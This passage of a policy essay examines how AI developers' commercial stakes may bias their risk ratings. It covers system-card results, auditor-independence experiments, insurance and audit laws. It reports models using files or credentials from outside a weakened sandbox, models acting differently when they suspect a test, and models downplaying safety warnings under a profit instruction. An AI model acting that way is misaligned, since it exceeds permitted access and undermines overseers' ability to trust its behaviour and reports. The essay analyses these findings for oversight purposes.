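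Anthropic raised its own risk rating, which a company in denial would be unlikely to do. But it did so only after the incidents, so the earlier "very low" may have been too confident. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to predict which way she will revise her forecast, because if she expected to raise it next month, she should raise it now. A long series of upward revisions would therefore suggest that a company kept setting its ratings too low.

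Anthropic's few ratings can't establish this. Each covered newer models than the one before, and a more capable model may really be more dangerous. A fair test would compare successive estimates of the same risk for the same model.

As with forecasts of extinction, a year without a catastrophe would be little evidence of whether the rating was right. Outsiders could score a company's forecasts of smaller events, such as whether a model will take a forbidden action in outside testing, but only if the company published percentages and defined the events in advance.

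### The assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released two versions of the model on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic published its assessment in a system card, which describes a model's tests and risks.

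The biology results illustrate how much depends on interpretation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the card's account of an exercise in which people worked with the model on scientific scenarios, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said that without the model they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours available. However, no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the card describes the model as poor at judging which ideas are new and which details matter.

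Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the second of its two biology thresholds. Without misstating a figure, someone hoping to release the model might give most weight to the 3 out of 10, and someone frightened of it to the 15 days. Mowshowitz agreed with the company's conclusion but wanted to know what results would have led to a different one.

The misalignment rating has stronger support. In one set of tests, Anthropic put models in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic had a clear commercial reason to want this improvement over Mythos 5.

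These figures are hard to interpret because Mythos 5.2 also more often suspected that it was in a test than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. In the assessment, a judge model scored test transcripts for signs that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced one of its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts met Anthropic's threshold for such an influence, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

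*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in the institute's tests a pre-release version of the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was being evaluated or behaved differently because of it.

cheema's main complaint is that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion of being tested changes the model's behaviour. An extreme assumption shows why this matters. Suppose that the model never broke the sandbox rules when it suspected a test, so that all of the violations came from the other scenarios. If it suspected a test in 43% of scenarios, it would have broken the rules in about 5% of the rest. If it suspected a test in 96% of them, the figure would be about 78%. These percentages come from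 different tests, and nobody has shown that the model behaves this way. The error could also run in the other direction, since a model that thinks a situation isn't real might break rules that it would otherwise follow.

The card covers misuse as well as misalignment. Anthropic uses automated filters to stop Fable from helping with dangerous biology and hacking. In early testing, the filters blocked about 55% fewer requests in Fable 5.2 than in Fable 5.1, and the company considers the new safeguards just as strong. Customers prefer fewer blocks, so the company benefits if people accept this judgment. Blocks could fall because the filters got better at recognizing harmless requests or because they got looser, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many dangerous requests each version lets through.

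### Whether the evidence supports the conclusions

In 2025, critics complained that companies published test results and declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI, for example, reported four biology tests of its o3 model. The model did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its threshold for serious concern, and did not explain what result would have led it to a different conclusion. Google DeepMind published the results of six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human scores.

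The complaint only partly applies to Anthropic's 2026 reports. The August report sets out a threat model, which describes how harm might happen, then argues for eight claims about misalignment and lists the argument's limitations, so a reader who disagrees can see which claim to dispute. Mowshowitz, who has often warned about the dangers of AI, thinks the company's overall judgments still amount to "vibes", although he believes they usually lead to good decisions. He also still finds the biology threshold unclear. At least 12 companies have safety policies, so improvements in Anthropic's reports may not be typical of the industry.

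In April, Anthropic wrote that it saw an "achievable path" to much better safety. A critic objected that Anthropic employees often don't believe the company could keep the risk low if it built extremely powerful AI within five years. Anthropic replied that it had meant only the failures it had found in Mythos Preview, and changed the text to say so. If the critic was right about the employees, the original sentence was more hopeful than their private views. That could have been deliberate, but careless drafting would explain it equally well.

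Outsiders do limited checks on the work. The research organisation METR tested both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic removes some passages from its public reports because they could help people misuse AI or are commercially sensitive. An internal "Stress-Testing Team" sees the full text. Its members can catch errors that outsiders can't, but they work for the same company and probably share many of its hopes.

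The sharpest disagreement about Mythos 5.2 concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A few days before Mowshowitz wrote, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should therefore have judged that its threshold had been crossed. In September, Anthropic had rated this risk as low for Mythos 5.1 because the model was much less capable than Anthropic's human researchers and its effect on the speed of research was in line with current trends. Anthropic described METR's tests of that model as consistent with its assessment.

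The disagreement is partly about definitions. If research were speeding up quickly every month, a new model could be dangerous and still be in line with the trend, so a standard based on the trend would never trigger a warning. But an estimate of 1.9 does not by itself prove that Anthropic's judgment was biased, because the figure describes the company's research as a whole, and the effect of one model may be smaller. Anthropic also has reasons to want a high estimate, since a model that doubles the speed of research would impress customers and investors.

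Mowshowitz's agreement about misalignment is some evidence against a large bias in that rating, because he doesn't work for the company and is more inclined than most people to see danger. But he judged evidence that the company had produced and selected, so if its tests were too easy, he and the company would both be wrong. Estimates from outsiders with full access to the model, perhaps auditors or insurers, would be a stronger benchmark if they made them before seeing the company's. If a company's estimates were lower than theirs for model after model, its stake would be a plausible cause, although the outsiders might have a stake in finding danger.

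### Risk compared with a rival's model

Some companies' safety policies allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* analyses these clauses. The argument for them is that a second unprotected model adds little danger if criminals can already use the rival's. Companies also argue that a careful developer shouldn't have to lose customers to a careless one.

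GovAI points out that the argument is weak for accidents, because harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a careful company has 100 million users and one serious accident per million, and a careless rival has 10 million users and five per million. Together they cause 150 accidents. If the careful company adopts the rival's standards and keeps its users, the total rises to 550, even though the rival's model was already available.

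The case is better for misuse, but it depends on a difficult comparison, because a company can't easily measure what a competitor's model can do and may not know all of its safeguards. That uncertainty would let the company's stake affect its judgment. Managers who are losing customers because of their own restrictions have a reason to believe the rival's model is just as capable and less protected, and they may find some evidence for both beliefs.

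GovAI also warns that standards could erode in small steps that nobody notices. If each new release carried 10% more risk than the one before, and each company judged its model only against the latest rival, ten releases would multiply the risk by about 2.6, yet no company would need to report a large increase. Standards could also collapse suddenly if one company's decision led several others to weaken their safeguards at the same time.

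OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains such a clause, but before relaxing its requirements the company would have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions address the concern about gradual erosion better than the one about measurement, since OpenAI would still judge its competitor itself. GovAI's objections apply to any company that kept such a clause in 2026, even if the company has never used it, but they don't show that any company has misjudged a competitor.

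### A profit instruction and an ambiguous warning

Companies increasingly use AI to assess AI. Anthropic's August report, for example, includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. If commercial pressure can influence a model's judgment of danger, it could affect a report even if every human author were impartial. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether an ordinary business instruction has this effect.

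Eight language models from different companies acted as a financial assistant at Meridian, a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read one document containing an ambiguous warning and a reassuring comment from an employee. In one document, workplace accidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that this was still below five, the number at which the board must be told. In another, seven of twelve near-accidents happened on a shift that accounted for 20% of working hours, and the manager put this down to that shift's good habit of reporting problems.

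The models' instructions were identical except for one paragraph. A third of the 3,600 trials omitted it. In another third, it made the company's profitability the model's primary objective but also warned against both raising trivial matters and missing important ones. The last third used a longer version that described the consequences of each mistake. A panel of three language models judged whether each answer had dismissed the risk. One of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also among the eight models tested.

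| | No objective | Profit objective | Profit objective with costs spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that dismissed the risk, change in percentage points | | +6.8 | +5.4 |
| Answers that recommended telling the board | 74.4% | 60.5% | 66.0% |
| Reasoning that acknowledged the risk and then dismissed it on financial grounds | 6.4% | 11.9% | 11.2% |

In every version, more than 99% of the models' written reasoning acknowledged the risk, so the models had not overlooked it. But they rated the same problem as less severe when they had the profit objective. Kunda described motivated reasoning in people, and So compares the models' ratings to it. The resemblance is in the pattern of answers, since the models were only instructed to pursue profit and had no income or status to lose. The written reasoning may also be an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer.

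The result varied widely by model. OpenAI's o4-mini became about 21 points more likely to dismiss the risk, and xAI's Grok 3 Mini shifted by more than 15 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model barely changed. With only eight models and such large differences, the average is a poor predictor of how another model would behave. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's shift fell from about 20 points to 3 when it did more reasoning before answering. The models tested were also older and mostly smaller than those companies use in late 2026.

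A sceptic could answer that the models were just following instructions. In reply, So notes that in a second experiment an equally forceful instruction to prioritise safety changed the answers by only 0.6 points, while a bare profit instruction changed them by 8.3. If the models merely followed instructions, So argues, the safety instruction should have had an effect too. But models that already put safety first would also show no change, and would still respond to an instruction about profit. A more convincing argument from So is that a business that asks for profitability does not usually mean that it wants to hear less about accidents, so following the instruction in this way would itself be a failure.

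As in an ideal test, the groups differed only in their instructions, but there was no outcome to check their answers against. The experiment used documents on which a competent reviewer could reasonably go either way. When the danger was obvious, every model raised the alarm whatever its instructions. The two sets of answers can't both be accurate on average, but the experiment doesn't show which is closer to the truth. Models without the profit objective might raise too many alarms.

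So's results don't show that AI has biased any company's risk report. Those reports draw on much more evidence than one fictional memo, human experts work on them, and the model that reviews a report may have no commercial objective in its instructions. But a company that uses AI to review its safety evidence could give the model the same evidence with and without a business objective, and publish any difference in the ratings. This test could be cheap, since rerunning So's main experiment costs about $123.

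## Tests of ways to take the stake out of a forecast

Pollution auditors in India reported far more honestly once the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them. The main American plans for outside checks on AI companies would still let the companies hire their own checkers. But people with nothing at stake can also forecast badly. Traders who bet on whether other people would meet their personal goals were too optimistic, and much of the correction came from the people who had set the goals.

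If removing a person's stake, and changing nothing else, improves their judgment, the stake was distorting it. Paying people for accuracy is a weaker test of whether a stake distorts judgment because it leaves the original stake in place. Changing who makes the judgment, or who hires that person, is a stronger test.

### Auditors the factories couldn't choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories with a high potential for pollution had to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. An audit could cost as little as $200 to $300, but taking and testing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

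Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed $900 from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
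- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these back-checks earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

Near the end, the colleges also back-checked some factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks |
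|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% |
| New system | 67% | 62% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old one, auditors had mostly invented figures that would attract no attention. For soot and dust, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The new system reduced this clustering but did not end it.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories under the new system. This suggests that the difference in reporting was not only due to better auditors joining the new system.

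About six months after the last audits, pollution at the factories under the new system was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of the difference is due to a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 without the most extreme readings.

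### Lying or sincere bias

The experiment shows that the auditors' financial interest had corrupted their reports, but mostly through strategic misreporting, since an auditor who writes down a figure without taking a sample knows he hasn't measured anything. The auditors were also reporting present pollution, which an instrument can measure, so they had much less room for wishful interpretation than someone forecasting the future.

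Duflo and colleagues cite an argument by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others that auditors deeply involved with a client can't remain impartial even if they try. Their experiment could not test this separately because they introduced most of the changes together, and each change could work in more than one way.

| Change | How it could reduce lying | How it could reduce sincere bias |
|---|---|---|
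| Random assignment | A harsh report no longer loses the auditor a client | The auditor has less reason to hope the factory is clean |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | The factory can't make the fee depend on the result | The fee covers proper measurements |
| Back-checks | A false report may come to light | The auditor may learn from past errors |
| Bonus for accuracy | Lying loses the auditor money | The auditor may measure more carefully |

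The bonus began a year after the other changes, which gives one clue to whether auditors were lying or sincerely biased. When the bonus started, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations under the new system and stayed flat under the old one. In the laboratory, bonuses did little to shift sincere bias unless people could get better evidence. The rise therefore suggests that many auditors already knew, or could easily find out, that their figures were too low. But the timing of the bonus wasn't random, so something else could have changed at the same time. Asking auditors for confidential estimates before they filed their official reports would have helped separate lying from sincere bias.

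### Betting on other people's goals

Users of Manifold, a prediction-market website that runs on play money, often open markets about their own lives, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. Other users bet on the answer. Most are strangers who gain nothing if the thesis gets written but win play money if they predict correctly, so they are nearly disinterested.

Earlier experiments suggested that observers with no stake in an outcome would forecast it well. For example, students' peers predicted the students' exam scores less optimistically and more accurately than the students did, because the peers gave more weight to past results. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested whether this advantage exists in betting markets. It compared 6,150 Manifold markets about their creators' own futures with 6,272 about outside events, such as elections and sports.

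| | Creator's own future | Outside events |
|---|---|---|
| Average final price, read as a probability | 49.4% | 42.8% |
| Share that came true | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| Overstatement | 4.4 points | 0.9 points |
| Brier score | 0.105 | 0.049 |
| Share of the correction supplied by the creator's own trades | 38% | 9% |

The two kinds of market tend to differ in price, size and duration, which explains part of the difference in overstatement. After adjusting for these differences, Chen and colleagues found that the markets about people's own futures were still 2.2 points more optimistic.

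The creators' hopeful bets were not the main cause of the overstatement. Nearly all the markets opened at 50%, and the overstatement appeared only once people began to trade. On the first day, observers lowered the price of outside events by 4.5 points on average, towards the lower rate at which such events happen. In markets about people's own goals and prospects, excluding misfortunes, they lowered it by only 0.8 points, although just 44% of these came true. Final prices were even more optimistic in markets where the creator never traded, with a gap of 5.7 points relative to similar markets about outside events.

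One explanation is that observers sympathised with the creators and hoped they would succeed. This fits the finding that prices were not too high when the question named something the creator would dread, such as falling ill or relapsing. But observers who had previously dealt with the creator on the website did no better or worse than strangers. The other explanation is that observers knew little besides the question and treated a stated goal as evidence that the person would achieve it. Chen and colleagues can't tell which is right, because the price of a misfortune would be lower whether observers disliked the thought of it or knew that misfortunes are rare.

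Lack of information reduced the forecasts' accuracy more than optimism did. In the researchers' breakdown, almost 90% of the gap between the Brier scores of 0.105 and 0.049 arose because prices separated successes from failures less well, and only about 5% came from miscalibration. A correction derived from earlier markets improved later forecasts by 1.5%, which could be due to chance. Subtracting a few points from every price can correct for optimism, but it adds no information about who has started writing a thesis.

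The creators had that information but used it late. Nearly half of their contribution to the correction came on the last day. Their purchases were on the winning side 4 points more often than strangers' were, though mostly at prices that already reflected the news. They could also influence the outcome and usually decided whether the goal counted as met. On the first day, their trades pushed prices further towards "yes" than the trades of people who asked about outside events did. So the study shows that the creators had useful knowledge, but not that they would have forecast better than the observers if both had forecast at the same moment.

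### When inside knowledge outweighs bias

The trade-off between independence and knowledge can be written with the Brier score. Suppose that insiders know the true probability p of each event but always understate it by b. An outsider has no bias but knows only the average probability. Let U be the error that even a perfect forecaster would make, because the events themselves are uncertain, and let V be the variance of the true probabilities around their average. The expected scores are

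Insiders = U + b²

Outsider = U + V

The insiders do better if their bias is smaller than the square root of V, which is the typical distance between a true probability and the average. If the outsider can learn a share r of what distinguishes the cases, the second score becomes U + (1 − r)V.

For example, if half of an AI company's models have a 60% chance of breaking a safety rule in outside tests and half have a 20% chance, U (the expected error of someone who knows each model's risk) is 0.20 and V (the variance in risk between models) is 0.04. Staff who know which models are which, but understate every risk by 15 points, forecast 45% and 5%. Their expected score is 0.2225, where lower is better. An outsider who forecasts 40% for every model gets 0.24, and would need to learn roughly 44% of what the staff know to match them.

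The better score may not lead to a better decision. If the company's policy is to hold back any model with a risk above 50%, both the staff and the outsider would release every model. Only someone with both the staff's knowledge and the outsider's independence would hold back the dangerous ones.

Giving outsiders full access could provide both. For AI, that would mean access to unreleased models, internal test results and the staff who ran the tests. But an outsider who depends on the company for access has a reason to please it. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that the organisations that test AI models are in this position and in practice help companies with their public relations. Outsiders would depend less on the company if a law guaranteed their access. Years of close contact could also lead outsiders to share the staff's hopes, which is one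 reason Gujarat let an audit firm inspect the same factory for no more than three years in a row.

In a second design, insiders still make the forecast, but it is recorded and scored later. In the example, a 15-point bias would be detectable after about 36 independent events, when it would be twice the likely size of a chance error. Readers could then add 15 points to the staff's next forecast. This should work better for biased insiders than it did for Manifold's observers, because the insiders already know which cases are dangerous. However, detecting a 5-point bias the same way would take about 320 events, and staff who expect readers to add 15 points could lower their forecasts further.

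The company would also have to record every forecast, including the embarrassing ones, before the outcome is known. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) similarly argues that audits begin too late if nobody keeps records at the time.

Opponents can also write the questions together, an approach that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. Suppose an AI company and one of its critics disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. They could agree in advance on a team to attack the safeguards, the number of hours it will get, and what counts as a breach, and then each publish a probability that a breach will occur. Both would still have a stake, but neither could choose a convenient definition of a breach after seeing the result. But they might leave out questions on which one side expects to lose, and the questions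 they agree on may cover only small dangers.

### Licensed verifiers for AI

Some legal scholars and policy advocates want governments to license private organisations to check AI companies. Governments would set the safety goals, and these verifiers would compete to develop ways of testing whether companies meet them. Supporters argue that legislators understand the technology less well than the companies do, and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. They hope verifiers will know more than a regulator and be more independent than the company's staff.

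The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would apply this model to the largest developers. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, large developers would need annual independent audits, and very large ones would also need continuing assessment by licensed verifiers. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a *Washington Examiner* opinion piece supporting the bill, says verifiers would report to the government's AI testing centre at least twice a year. If they judged a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

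AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, giving them a reason to be lenient. Fathom, a non-profit that has drafted model legislation of this kind, replies in effect that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable.

The Gujarat experiment supports the objection. The regulator there could already strip auditors of their certification for false reports, and the rules required qualified staff and limited each team to 15 factories. About 29% of readings were still falsely reported as compliant. The threat of losing certification did little when nobody regularly checked the auditors' work and factories could shop for a lenient auditor.

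The Gujarat reforms would be harder to apply to AI. A regulator could assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers, but there are only a handful of very large developers and perhaps few organisations able to assess them. Although any certified auditor in Gujarat could take a water sample, a verifier picked at random might not understand a company's newest model, and would then be like the Manifold observers, independent but short of information. A second team could repeat some of the verifier's tests without warning, as the colleges did, but it couldn't measure the true chance of a catastrophe. The reforms would therefore protect better against invented test results than against sincere misjudgment of what the results mean.

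Independent funding is a more modest version of the same idea. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* points out that many organisations that assess AI are small and can easily come to depend on money from the companies they assess.

### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the danger will pay out more in claims than it collects in premiums, and one that overestimates it will lose customers to cheaper rivals. A verifier hired by the developer, by contrast, mainly loses business by being too strict.

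This incentive is weaker for rare disasters. Suppose an AI company has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. An insurer should charge at least $20 million a year. If it puts the risk at 1% and charges $10 million, it will lose $10 million a year on average, but there is an 82% chance that it will get no claims in the first ten years, which would make its managers look shrewd. An insurer also can't lose more than it owns, so one with $5 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster does $5 billion or $50 billion of damage, and it would face no claims at all if AI killed everyone.

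Insurers may also know too little about the AI their customers use. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models customers use, how customers control them, or whether the claimed safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Several insurers, including AIG, have asked for permission to limit their cover for AI mistakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. One insurer said the technology was too much of a "black box" to establish liability. These problems concern businesses that use AI as well as the companies that develop it, and a law could force developers to give insurers the information they lack.

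An essay from the Institute for Law & AI is about whether insurers will spread good safety practices or merely help their customers avoid liability in court. Its author works for a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, so he or she has a stake in the answer.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that governments could require developers to issue catastrophe bonds, which could cover larger losses than one insurer can. Investors would put up money, receive regular payments from the developer, and lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happened. The payments they demanded would serve as a public forecast of the danger, made by people who lose money if they underestimate it. But most investors would be outsiders, so the forecast would be limited by what they knew.

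### What the law required by late 2026

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of the leading AI developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers must hire an independent auditor themselves, and that the audits don't begin until 1 January 2028. California and New York also require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but neither requires an audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) recounts that New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it disappeared during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence.

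Connecticut chose a voluntary scheme. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers, and a company they certify will have a stronger position in court but not full protection from liability. A California bill that would have offered more complete protection failed. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent assessment in some circumstances.

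The FRONTIER Act was still a bill. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). PRIA, a website that summarises legislation, mentions conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers. These might answer part of the objection about referees if they governed who chooses and pays the verifiers.

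CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports mandatory outside audits. A company that expected audits to expose problems would be less likely to support them, but the bill would also replace differing state rules with a single national standard, which a large developer might want for other reasons.

In late 2026, outside testing of AI models in the United States still depended largely on the companies' consent. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether a company has followed its own safety framework, but a company could still pass if its staff sincerely rated a danger far too low and then did everything the framework requires at that rating.
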